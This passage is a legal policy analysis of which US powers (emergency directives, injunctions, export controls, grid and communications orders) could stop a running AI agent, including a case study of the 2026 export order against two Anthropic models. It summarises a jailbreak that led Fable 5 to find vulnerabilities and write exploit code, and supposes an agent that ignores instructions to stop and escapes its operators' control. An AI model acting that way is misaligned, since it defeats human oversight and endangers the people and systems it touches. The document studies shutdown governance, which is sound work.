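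The government has much firmer powers over its own computers. If a threat or incident seriously endangers a federal agency's information security, the Secretary of Homeland Security can issue an emergency directive that requires the agency to take any lawful action to protect its systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of that department, exercises this power. On the evening of 13 December 2020, after intruders compromised network software made by SolarWinds, CISA told agencies to disconnect the affected products by noon the next day.

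Such a directive could require every civilian agency to disconnect the agent and cancel its credentials. It also covers systems that contractors run for an agency, including any of the cloud operator's machines that handle an agency's information. It does not apply to military, intelligence and other national security systems, which have their own chains of command. It also does not bind the developer or its private customers, so the agent would keep running at (a) and on most of the machines at (b). Private companies often follow CISA's advice, but they have no duty to.

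The government can also stop buying a product. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets the Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence order agencies in their respective areas to exclude a supplier that poses a supply-chain risk and to remove its products from their systems. The supplier normally receives notice and has 30 days to respond. For a particular purchase, an agency can postpone the notice and response if there is an urgent national security need. The Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026, after a dispute over the military use of its models, and the company went to court. Its models remained available to other customers throughout.

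An exclusion puts commercial pressure on a developer, but it leaves the servers at (a) and (b) running. Contracts are a better option. Bullock and colleagues considered it reasonably likely that the government would attach conditions to federal funding to oversee AI. A contract could require a developer or cloud operator to keep a working means of stopping its agents and to use it when the government asks. In an emergency, enforcing that contract would be easier than finding a statute to rely on, but it would not bind companies that do no federal business.

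### Going to court

A federal judge can order a company to switch off a system. In an emergency, the judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, even before hearing from the company, if the government shows that immediate and irreparable harm would otherwise follow. The order lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it. To keep the system off for longer, the government needs a preliminary injunction. It must show that it will probably win the case, that irreparable harm is likely without the injunction, and that fairness and the public interest favour granting one.

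The government also needs a legal claim, because a judge cannot shut down a system merely for being dangerous. It has to identify a law that the defendant is breaking or is about to break, and that law must allow the government to seek an injunction. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can seek one against an unfair business practice. This includes conduct likely to cause substantial injury, if consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury and the conduct's benefits do not outweigh it. A developer that left an agent running while it emptied customers' bank accounts might meet that test. The test probably would not cover an agent that was only ignoring an instruction to stop, at least until it threatened somebody's money or safety.

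The Attorney General can likewise ask a court to halt an ongoing fraud, but fraud requires someone who intends to deceive. *In re Debs* (1895) is a broader precedent. The Supreme Court upheld an injunction against the leaders of a railway strike, holding that the government could go to court to remove obstructions to interstate commerce and the mail. Government lawyers might cite the case if an agent were disrupting payments or transport across the country. It is hard to predict whether a modern court would extend it to software, and the agent in the example case has not yet disrupted anything.

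An injunction binds the parties to the case, their employees and anyone who knowingly acts with them. An order against the developer would therefore cover the servers at (a), where the developer can carry it out. For the cloud at (b), the government would do better to also name the cloud operator as a defendant. A court can also use the All Writs Act of 1789 to make a third party give reasonable technical help in carrying out the court's orders. The Supreme Court approved this in 1977, when the FBI needed a telephone company's help to record the numbers dialled from a suspect's line.

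If the government has a valid claim, an injunction is the existing power most likely to stop the agent at both locations. Its main weakness is that the government may struggle to get the evidence it needs. The developer's engineers are the first to know about the danger, and a judge will want sworn statements about what the agent is doing and why the developer's own measures are inadequate. A developer that resists may be the only party able to provide that evidence, while one that wants the agent stopped will provide it but hardly needs an order.

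### Acting without a statute

In a crisis, a President might order the developer and the cloud operator to shut the agent down, relying on his constitutional duty to protect the country. The main obstacle is *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman feared that a strike would cut off steel for weapons, so he ordered Charles Sawyer, his Secretary of Commerce, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman. Justice Black wrote for the Court that the President's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither allowed the seizure.

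Lawyers for an AI company would be sure to compare a shutdown order with this case, because the government argued that it had to act urgently. The Defense Production Act then contained a procedure for taking property, but the government had not followed it, describing it as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming for the crisis which was at hand". The Court did not accept urgency as a substitute for legal authority. Congress has since allowed that part of the Act to lapse.

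Later courts have relied most on a separate opinion by Justice Jackson, who sorted presidential actions by their relation to the will of Congress. The President's power is strongest when Congress has authorised his action and weakest when he acts against its wishes. Where Congress has said nothing, he acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", and the result may depend more on events than on legal theory. Truman was in the weakest position because in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected giving Presidents the power to seize plants in labour disputes.

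An order to stop an AI agent would probably fall in the zone of twilight, because Congress has neither created a shutdown power nor clearly refused one. A member of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, but a pending bill does not show what Congress wants. If Congress voted such a power down, an order would look much more like Truman's seizure of the steel mills. The government could argue that switching off one program for a few days intrudes less on a company's property than taking over a mill, and that a President has more latitude to repel a sudden attack. The second argument would carry weight if the agent were breaking into military networks, but little if it had caused only small damage.

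An unlawful order may still work for a time. Truman's seizure lasted about three weeks before a district judge ruled against it and eight weeks before the Supreme Court ended it, and the companies obeyed while they sued. A developer that received an order from the White House might also comply before challenging it. Emergency planners should not count on this, because a company could ask for a restraining order the same day, and an invalid order might not protect a cloud operator from its customer's claim for damages.

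### Executive Order 14,409 and the White House Accord

An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it cannot give them powers over private companies that neither Congress nor the Constitution has granted. President Trump's Executive Order 14,409 of 2 June 2026 claims few such powers. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", meaning those whose abilities in hacking and computer defence pass a threshold that the government sets through classified tests. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners.

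Section 3(c) of the executive order states that nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing or government approval of new models. Officials therefore cannot treat the voluntary framework as a source of power, but they can still use compulsory measures that other laws authorise, because section 5 leaves that authority untouched. Ten days after signing the order, the administration used export controls against Anthropic. Perez concludes that the order gave no legal basis for doing so.

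The order would be of little use against the agent in the example case, because its framework deals with models before their release and this agent is already on sale. The threshold concerns cyber capabilities, so it might leave out an agent that mismanages a power grid but is not unusually good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service adds that developers may decline to take part, and that the review may be too short to find every risk. Outsiders cannot easily check how the framework works. On 9 September 2026 a coalition was still urging the President to make the framework public, in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026).

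Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into or damage computers. Prosecution punishes a person after the event, and in the example case there may be no guilty person. The order's firmest instruction requires CISA to issue binding directives for the government's own networks.

President Trump and six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the accord commits each company to internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees them all. The accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's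 *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method.

The Accord addresses the relevant kind of failure. As reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), it commits companies to ensuring that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" and to promptly identifying and resolving any issues. But it gives no official the power to order a stop, and its four commitments do not include maintaining a working means of shutdown. It also has a gap at location (b). Google is a large cloud operator as well as a developer, but Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing, and their companies run much of the world's cloud computing.

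A voluntary promise can still have some legal force, because the FTC has long treated a company's failure to keep its public promises as a deceptive practice. If a signatory told its customers that it had these controls when it did not, the FTC could bring a case. The threat of a case might encourage companies to prepare, but a case would take months and so would not help anyone stop a running agent.

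### The powers compared

The table applies each power to an agent that is already running at (a) and (b).

| Power | Condition | Speed | (a) Developer's own servers | (b) Another firm's cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | National security or foreign policy grounds, and an export or a release of technology to a foreign person | Same day, by letter | Can keep weights and technology from foreigners; probably cannot stop the agent running | Same limits |
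| IEEPA | Declared emergency, a threat substantially from abroad, and a foreign interest in the property | Same day | Unlikely to apply to an American firm's machines | May apply to machines rented by a foreign customer |
| National Emergencies Act | The President declares an emergency and names the powers he will use | Same day | Nothing without another statute | Nothing without another statute |
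| Defense Production Act, Title I | Need related to national defence; the power is temporary | Quick to order, slower to carry out | Untested as a way to stop a system | Priority orders might displace the agent's work |
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Information needed to administer the Act; the power is temporary | Days or longer if the company objects | Information and inspection only | Information and inspection only |
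| CISA emergency directive | Serious threat to a civilian agency's information security | Within a day | Can end civilian agencies' use of the agent | Covers systems run on an agency's behalf |
| Procurement exclusion | Supply-chain risk | Usually weeks | Ends federal purchases only | Ends federal purchases only |
| Court injunction | A legal claim the government may bring, with evidence of irreparable harm | Hours to days | Can stop the agent | Can stop the agent if the order covers the cloud operator |
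| Presidential order without a statute | A basis in the Constitution | Immediate, until a court intervenes | Legally doubtful | Legally doubtful |
| Executive Order 14,409 | The developer volunteers | Up to 30 days' access before release | No power to stop | No power to stop |
| White House Accord | The company signed | No deadline | Relies on the developer's own controls | Microsoft and Amazon have not signed |

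## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

On Friday 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. Officials had no law for shutting down a model, so they used export controls. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

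The department did not publish its order, and for the first few days outsiders knew its terms only from Anthropic's description. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Most of the detail about the evidence behind the order still comes from Anthropic.

### The order and the withdrawal

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are versions of a single underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive cybersecurity work.

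Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. Given the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government then learned of Amazon's report. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House.

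Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would not confirm or deny that report when a House committee questioned him in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models.

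The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not say why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the order also covered its foreign employees. Its other models stayed available.

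Lutnick's letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. A developer that verified its customers' identities could have obeyed it and kept serving most of the country, so the worldwide shutdown resulted partly from how Anthropic ran its business.

### What the two sides said about the danger

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's version. He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. He described the jailbreak as serious enough to help make a cyber weapon work, and export controls as a last resort. An unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

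Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release, and none had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. The company doubted that any developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak. It argued that if one were enough to recall a model, developers could hardly release new models.

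After reviewing Amazon's report, Anthropic said that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of those vulnerabilities. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong commercial interest in the result. But other firms make some of the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could check much of the claim. The officials' reported statements contain no comparable detail.

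The government may have had reason to worry despite Anthropic's tests. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 differ only in their safeguards. An official who saw those safeguards fail once might reasonably fear a worse failure. The tests are stronger evidence against the decision to single out Anthropic. Four members of Congress, two from each party, questioned that decision on 18 June in a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). They asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had judged them all by the same standard.

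### How access returned

Access to the models returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that there were now appropriate safeguards for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The letter did not mention Fable 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore returned first, presumably because the government could name everyone who would use it.

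On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. A set of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5, while Anthropic kept negotiating access for its other American and foreign partners.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. The company says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that judgment applied to the old safeguards, the department's own experts did not share the alarm that led to the order, but this account of their view comes from Anthropic.

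Anthropic also committed to giving the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, reporting significant jailbreaks quickly, providing staff and computing power for joint research, and working towards a voluntary industry standard. Some of these commitments continue work it was already doing. It is unclear whether Commerce demanded any of them in return for lifting the order. The four members of Congress had asked what criteria the department would use and who would decide. The passages that the press quoted from Lutnick's letter of 26 June mention only "significant progress" and appropriate safeguards, so another developer could not work out from them what it had to do.

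### Was using the model an export?

The order was lawful only if giving a foreigner access to the models counted as an export, the models were something Commerce could control in this way, and the department followed the right procedure. The government's case is weakest on the first point.

The order was an "is informed" letter, a notice to a single company like the one Nvidia received in 2022. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has often sent such letters about chip exports to China. Those letters concerned particular customers, but this one covered every foreign national in the world.

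Lutnick relied on both kinds of export: sending an item abroad, and releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States (a "deemed export" in the regulations). When someone in Paris uses Fable 5, only the model's answer crosses the border. Harvard Law Review explains that the Commerce Department has usually taken "release" to mean handing over something that embodies the technology, such as source code. In 2016 the department said that theoretical access to technology is not a release, and that a brief look at an item is not necessarily one. By that standard, answering a foreign user's questions is probably not a release.

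Commerce's best reply is probably that access to a model amounts to a release, because a competitor can extract what the model has learned through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But ordinary software raises a similar problem, and the regulations do not treat giving a foreign person object code, the form of a program that a computer executes, as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it. It would be odd to treat a model's answers more strictly.

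Rozenshtein suggested another basis for the order. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool might itself be technology. This avoids the argument about release, because the user plainly receives the answer. It would support a ban on particular kinds of answer more easily than a ban on all access, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole. To justify that broader restriction, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, the point the two sides disputed.

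Congress's behaviour also counts against Commerce. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had urged Congress to pass the bill, which has not become law. A judge might well ask why BIS sought this power if it already had it. This would not decide the case, since agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have.

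Rozenshtein is the best-known defender of the order's legality, but his defence was limited. He called the legal framework "facially plausible", partly in contrast with the Pentagon's attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which he thought legally dubious. He wrote on 15 June, before the text of the letter was public, and he too thought it far from clear that remote use is an export. He and Harvard Law Review agree that the government's legal case is strongest for the weights themselves. An order that kept the weights from Anthropic's foreign employees would have been much easier to defend, but the public could have kept using Fable 5.

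### Were the models controlled items?

Commerce normally controls a technology by adding it to a list. It added model weights in January 2025 through the AI Diffusion Rule, but in May 2025 BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The entry for weights was still on the list at the time of the June 2026 order, because the formal rescission that removed it came in November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports.

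Lutnick instead cited a regulation on exports for military intelligence. The regulation concerns users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order also applied to Canadians and Germans. Lutnick did not specify in the letter what military-intelligence use anyone was making of the models. Treating every foreigner as a military-intelligence user would be poorly justified even if, as the government might argue, Anthropic could not tell a Russian intelligence officer from a Canadian programmer. That difficulty would be a good reason to make the company check its customers.

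He also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. This section fits better, because an advanced AI model could well qualify. But interim controls still restrict exports, so the government would also have to win the first argument.

Anthropic could also have relied on an exception for software that is already widely available. The exception is an awkward fit, because anyone could use Fable 5 but nobody outside the company could obtain a copy. However, Commerce would have found it hard to raise that objection. If using the model amounts to receiving its technology, Anthropic had arguably already made that technology widely available by offering Fable 5 to the public.

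Harvard Law Review judged that sanctions law would have given the government an even weaker legal basis. The Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia, but it does so under IEEPA, which exempts informational materials.

### What process did Commerce owe?

The four members of Congress wrote that the Act requires interagency review and public notice before Commerce identifies an emerging technology for control, and asked whether the department had completed both. Kessler told the House committee in July that there had been no interagency review. He said none was necessary because "is informed" letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review export licence applications.

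Kessler's comparison of an "is informed" letter with a licence decision answers only part of the members' question, which was about the procedure for declaring something an emerging technology. If the order depended on the emerging-technology section, Commerce still had to explain why it could skip that section's steps. Relying only on the military-intelligence regulation would be simpler to explain, but that regulation did not fit the order's worldwide scope.

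Urgency is a good reason to act before consulting the public, but a weaker reason to give the company no explanation, since a short summary of Amazon's report would have taken little time to write. Anthropic objected that the order had not followed a transparent process based on technical facts. The company's statement accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Two days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling for mandatory independent tests of advanced models, including tests for loss of control.

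### The lawsuit and the later rule

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access to the models, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, asked the judge to set it aside, and said it would seek a preliminary order to stop its enforcement. Legion called the harm "existential", while Anthropic, which was not a party to the suit, said it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter, as quoted in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

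Legion dropped the case soon after the government lifted the order, according to *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026). The suit therefore ended without a decision on whether using a model is an export.

Courts have reached different conclusions in Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon. In August Judge Rita Lin found that the supply-chain designation and a government-wide ban on the company's products were unlawful retaliation, and that Anthropic had not received the notice it was due, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. In September a divided appeals court in Washington accepted the Pentagon's national security reasons for excluding the company's models from its supply chain, as Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports. A developer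 could cite the first decision to challenge an order issued without reasons, and the government could cite the second to argue that judges should defer to it.

Commerce has since made a rule about remote access, but it deals with chips. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence to export advanced chips to foreign data centres that provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau and certain other countries. BIS had previously advised that the export regulations did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The new rule avoids that problem by regulating how people may use chips after export. WilmerHale still doubts that the Act authorises the whole rule. The rule would not help officials withdraw a model that runs in an American data centre.

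A legally doubtful power can still influence companies that do not want to challenge it. Kessler told the committee that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route in the June executive order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. This was not an order, but it came when the controls on Anthropic were still recent.

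### The same order in a loss-of-control event

In June, the government was concerned about misuse, and specifically about what people might persuade Fable 5 to do. Neither side suggested that either model had acted without instructions or resisted being turned off. The withdrawal shows that a cooperative developer can cut off customers' access to a model worldwide within hours, including access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. It is much weaker evidence about whether a developer can stop work that an agent has started on its own.

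In the example case, the same letter might slow the response. It would allow the developer's American staff to keep the agent running, while barring foreign engineers from a model they might be trying to stop. Rozenshtein raised a similar concern about the June order, which could have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak. Officials could license the foreign engineers individually, but they would have to think of it in the first hours.

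Evidence of a loss of control would also be harder to get. Amazon's researchers could test Fable 5 and write a report that others could check. If an agent running on its developer's own servers ignored an instruction, outsiders might see nothing unusual, and the government would have to learn of it from the developer. Anthropic complied with the June order on the day it arrived, although it disagreed with it. A developer that wanted to keep its system running could have gone to court that weekend with strong arguments about the meaning of "export".

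After the dispute, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for jailbreak severity. The draft scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The scale could make future decisions about misuse less arbitrary. But it does not measure whether operators can still stop the system, so an agent with ordinary abilities that ignored every instruction to stop could score close to zero.

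Deciding when to switch the system back on would also be harder. Anthropic could test its new classifier by repeating the prompts from Amazon's report and counting how many it blocked. In the example case, the engineers do not know why the agent ignored them, so they would have no equivalent test until they found the cause. They could still restart the agent in stages, as with Mythos 5, first for a few known users and with the agent cut off from payments and the power grid.

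## Powers over electricity, communications and other critical systems

When a developer cannot or will not stop its agent, officials can still try to protect the systems that the agent controls or has entered. American law gives them emergency powers over electricity grids, communications, transport and stock markets. Congress wrote each power for a particular danger, such as a saboteur, a war or a defective aircraft, and an AI system that has escaped its operators resembles some of these dangers much more than others.

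### What "shutting it down" can mean

At location (c) in the example case, an electricity company uses the agent to schedule its power plants. A proposal to shut the system down there could mean any of three actions.

| Action | Effect at the electricity company | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting the company from the agent | Staff schedule the plants by hand or with other software | The agent runs elsewhere, and instructions it has already sent may still take effect |
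| Stopping the company's own operations | Plants shut down and customers may lose power | The agent runs on the developer's servers |
| Cutting power or network access to the data centre that runs the model | The company's program loses the model, so scheduling stops unless a fallback is ready | Copies in other places; after a network cut, the machines inside the data centre too |

The company can disconnect itself without an order. It would need one only if it did not know about the danger, disputed it, or wanted legal protection.

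Companies sometimes stop a whole service because they cannot be sure that a smaller step is enough. In May 2021 criminals infected the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half of the fuel used on the East Coast. The company feared the infection could spread to the equipment that controlled the pipeline, so it shut the pipeline for five days, and filling stations across the Southeast ran out of fuel. It might have kept the pipeline running if it had been sure it could isolate the infected computers.

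### Grid security emergencies

Section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2015, comes closest to the situation at (c). Once the President identifies a "grid security emergency" in writing, the Secretary of Energy may, without notice or a hearing, order the measures the Secretary judges necessary to protect or restore the grid's reliability. An order lasts up to 15 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 15 more days at a time if the President confirms in writing each time that the emergency, or the need for the measures, continues.

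Such an order could make the electricity company disconnect the agent and schedule its plants by hand. It might also apply to the developer. Under the U.S. Code, an order can apply to any "owner, user, or operator" of critical electric infrastructure, which includes "virtual" systems belonging to the bulk-power system (broadly, large power plants and high-voltage lines, but not local distribution). The wording allows a government lawyer to argue, though it would be a stretch, that scheduling software is such a system and that a developer whose servers run the model behind it is one of its operators.

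The definition of the emergency is a bigger obstacle. It covers a geomagnetic storm, a direct physical attack, and "a malicious act using electronic communication or an electromagnetic pulse". A malicious act or a storm counts only if it disrupts the electronics or networks that the grid depends on and significantly harms the grid's reliability. The President can act once the event and its effects are imminent. The section does not define "malicious".

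Whether the agent's behaviour qualifies depends on its cause. The definition covers behaviour caused by an intruder's hidden instruction, because a person acted maliciously using electronic communication. It does not cover a software defect, however great the damage. It is less clear whether it covers an agent pursuing a goal that it picked up in training. The text does not require the act to be a person's, and security engineers routinely call software malicious. But they usually mean that its author had bad intentions, and malice in law is normally a state of mind. Congress also included one cause with no human behind it, the geomagnetic storm, and named it separately. A court would probably conclude that an AI system with no human attacker falls outside the section.

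The President might not have to win that argument during the event. Nobody would know the cause in the first hours, and the section sets no standard of proof. If there were some sign of an intrusion, he could declare an emergency and expect judges to defer to him, as they usually do. The declaration would be much harder to defend if the developer's engineers had already traced the AI's behaviour to its training.

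The Energy Department's *Internal Procedures for Issuance of a Grid Security Emergency Order* (eCFR, 2018) calls for at least one meeting of an internal emergency council and, where time allows, consultation with grid operators and the Canadian and Mexican governments. The Secretary can replace these steps with others. The procedures also cover how an order ends, which the June order against Anthropic did not. The Secretary may rescind a grid order after finding that the emergency is over and that companies have sufficiently taken the protective measures, and a company can petition for this on the same grounds. If the emergency involved an AI agent, the company might struggle to show that disconnecting the agent had been enough while the cause remained unknown.

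A company that obeys an order does not violate the Federal Power Act or the reliability standards under it by doing so, unless it is grossly negligent. The section does not mention breach-of-contract claims by the AI supplier.

In practice, a grid operator might act first. Reliability coordinators, which oversee regions of the American grid, can give utilities binding operating instructions in real time without a presidential declaration or proof of malice. A coordinator could tell the company to disregard the agent's schedule and run particular plants, but it has no authority over the developer.

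### Orders to keep the power on

Section 202(c) of the same Act does not require malice. It lets the Secretary act on a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, fuel or equipment, or "other causes", as quoted in National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*. The Secretary can then order companies to generate, deliver, exchange or transmit electricity, without any declaration by the President.

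The power is therefore designed to obtain electricity, so it is of limited use for stopping a machine. Klass and Owen (2026), in *The President and the Power Grid*, trace federal control of electricity to wartime crises, when the government built new supplies and managed existing ones. At (c), an order under section 202(c) would be most useful after the company had disconnected the agent, because the Secretary could require other plants to run if scheduling by hand left a shortage.

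A bolder Secretary might use the same order to dictate how the company schedules its plants. One of the Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) already directs a grid operator to minimise the cost of running a Colorado coal unit and to use it only in the hours when the emergency requires it. Requiring human staff to approve every schedule would be a modest extension, provided that there was an electricity emergency.

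Courts have recently become stricter about what counts as an emergency. The Department of Energy issued 21 orders under section 202(c) between 1977 and 2024, according to the National Law Review, and then 61 in two years, several of them to keep old power plants open. In *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), the D.C. Circuit set aside an order to keep a Michigan coal plant running. The plant's owner had spent years arranging replacements, and state regulators had approved its closure. *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep* (Howland, 2026) quotes the judges' warning that the department's reading of "emergency" invited "frequent federal interventions".

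The D.C. Circuit's ruling should not prevent the Department of Energy from issuing an emergency order after an AI agent suddenly disrupts the electricity supply. The department's regulations define an emergency as an unexpected shortage, which may follow an unexpected breakdown, as Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority To Prevent Coal Plant* (2026) points out. But the ruling would make it risky to issue an order on the grounds that an agent might one day cause a shortage.

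Recent orders from the US Department of Energy reduce the power that data centres take from the grid, but do not switch the data centres off. During a heat wave in May 2026, the department let PJM, the grid operator for about 67 million people in the eastern United States, curtail the power that data centres draw, as Zhang (2026) reports in *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts*. The department's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) applies to PJM and to backup generation, and its *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) describes a similar order for Texas in January. A data centre that starts its own generators takes less from the grid while its computers keep running. To stop an AI model, someone would also have to turn off the generators and batteries, but these orders require them to run.

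### Radio and wire

The President's main emergency powers over communications are in section 606 of title 47 of the U.S. Code. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) says they apply in "wartime" or a "national emergency". But the section sets different conditions for radio and wire, and most of a data centre's traffic travels by cable.

The President can close radio stations after proclaiming that there is a war, a threat of war, or "a state of public peril or disaster or other national emergency", if he considers it necessary for national security or defence. A serious loss-of-control event could meet that test. But closing radio stations would hardly affect an AI agent whose servers use fibre-optic cable, and it could hurt an electricity company that monitors remote equipment by radio.

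The same subsection lets the President close devices that emit electromagnetic radiation across a very wide range of frequencies, but only if they are "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Servers do not meet that condition, although computers emit such radiation and Bullock and colleagues' table describes the section as a power over devices. Congress was thinking in 1951 of equipment that might guide an enemy.

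The power over wire communication is much closer to what officials would want, because it covers closing "any facility or station". The President can use it only after proclaiming "a state or threat of war involving the United States". In June 1941 the Department of Justice (1941) advised that the President could close radio stations in a national emergency but had no equivalent power over telephone and telegraph lines. A report to Congress explained that the President's First World War authority over wires was no longer in force. Congress granted a new power in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and limited it to war or the threat of war.

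An AI agent running on an American company's servers outside its operators' control does not amount to a threat of war, unless there is evidence that a foreign government is behind it. Even if an order were valid, the penalty for disobeying it would be weak. A company that wilfully disobeyed would face a fine of at most $5,000, or $20,000 if it meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Individuals risk a year in prison, which might worry the company's executives more.

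At (c), shutting down the cable between the electricity company and the data centre would disconnect the company from the agent, but the agent would keep working inside the data centre. The shutdown could also cut off staff who needed the cable to run the grid by hand. The company or its network provider could instead block only the connection between the company and the agent.

### Transport, and the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

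Transport regulators can often act without identifying an attacker. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can issue an immediate order when its head believes there is an air safety emergency. The Federal Railroad Administration can restrict or forbid an unsafe practice that creates an emergency involving a hazard of death, injury or significant environmental harm. In August 2013, after the Lac-Mégantic disaster, it used this power to limit when railways could leave trains with dangerous cargo unattended. If a company asks for a review of such an order and the agency does not finish it within 30 days, the order lapses unless the agency finds in writing that the emergency continues.

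The Transportation Security Administration can issue security directives without prior consultation when it must act immediately to protect transport security. The directives lapse after 90 days unless an oversight board ratifies them. After the Colonial Pipeline shutdown, the agency used them to make pipeline companies, and later railways, separate their control systems from their business networks. It could presumably tell companies to disconnect an AI agent too, but the word "security" suggests a deliberate threat, so a company could object if there was none.

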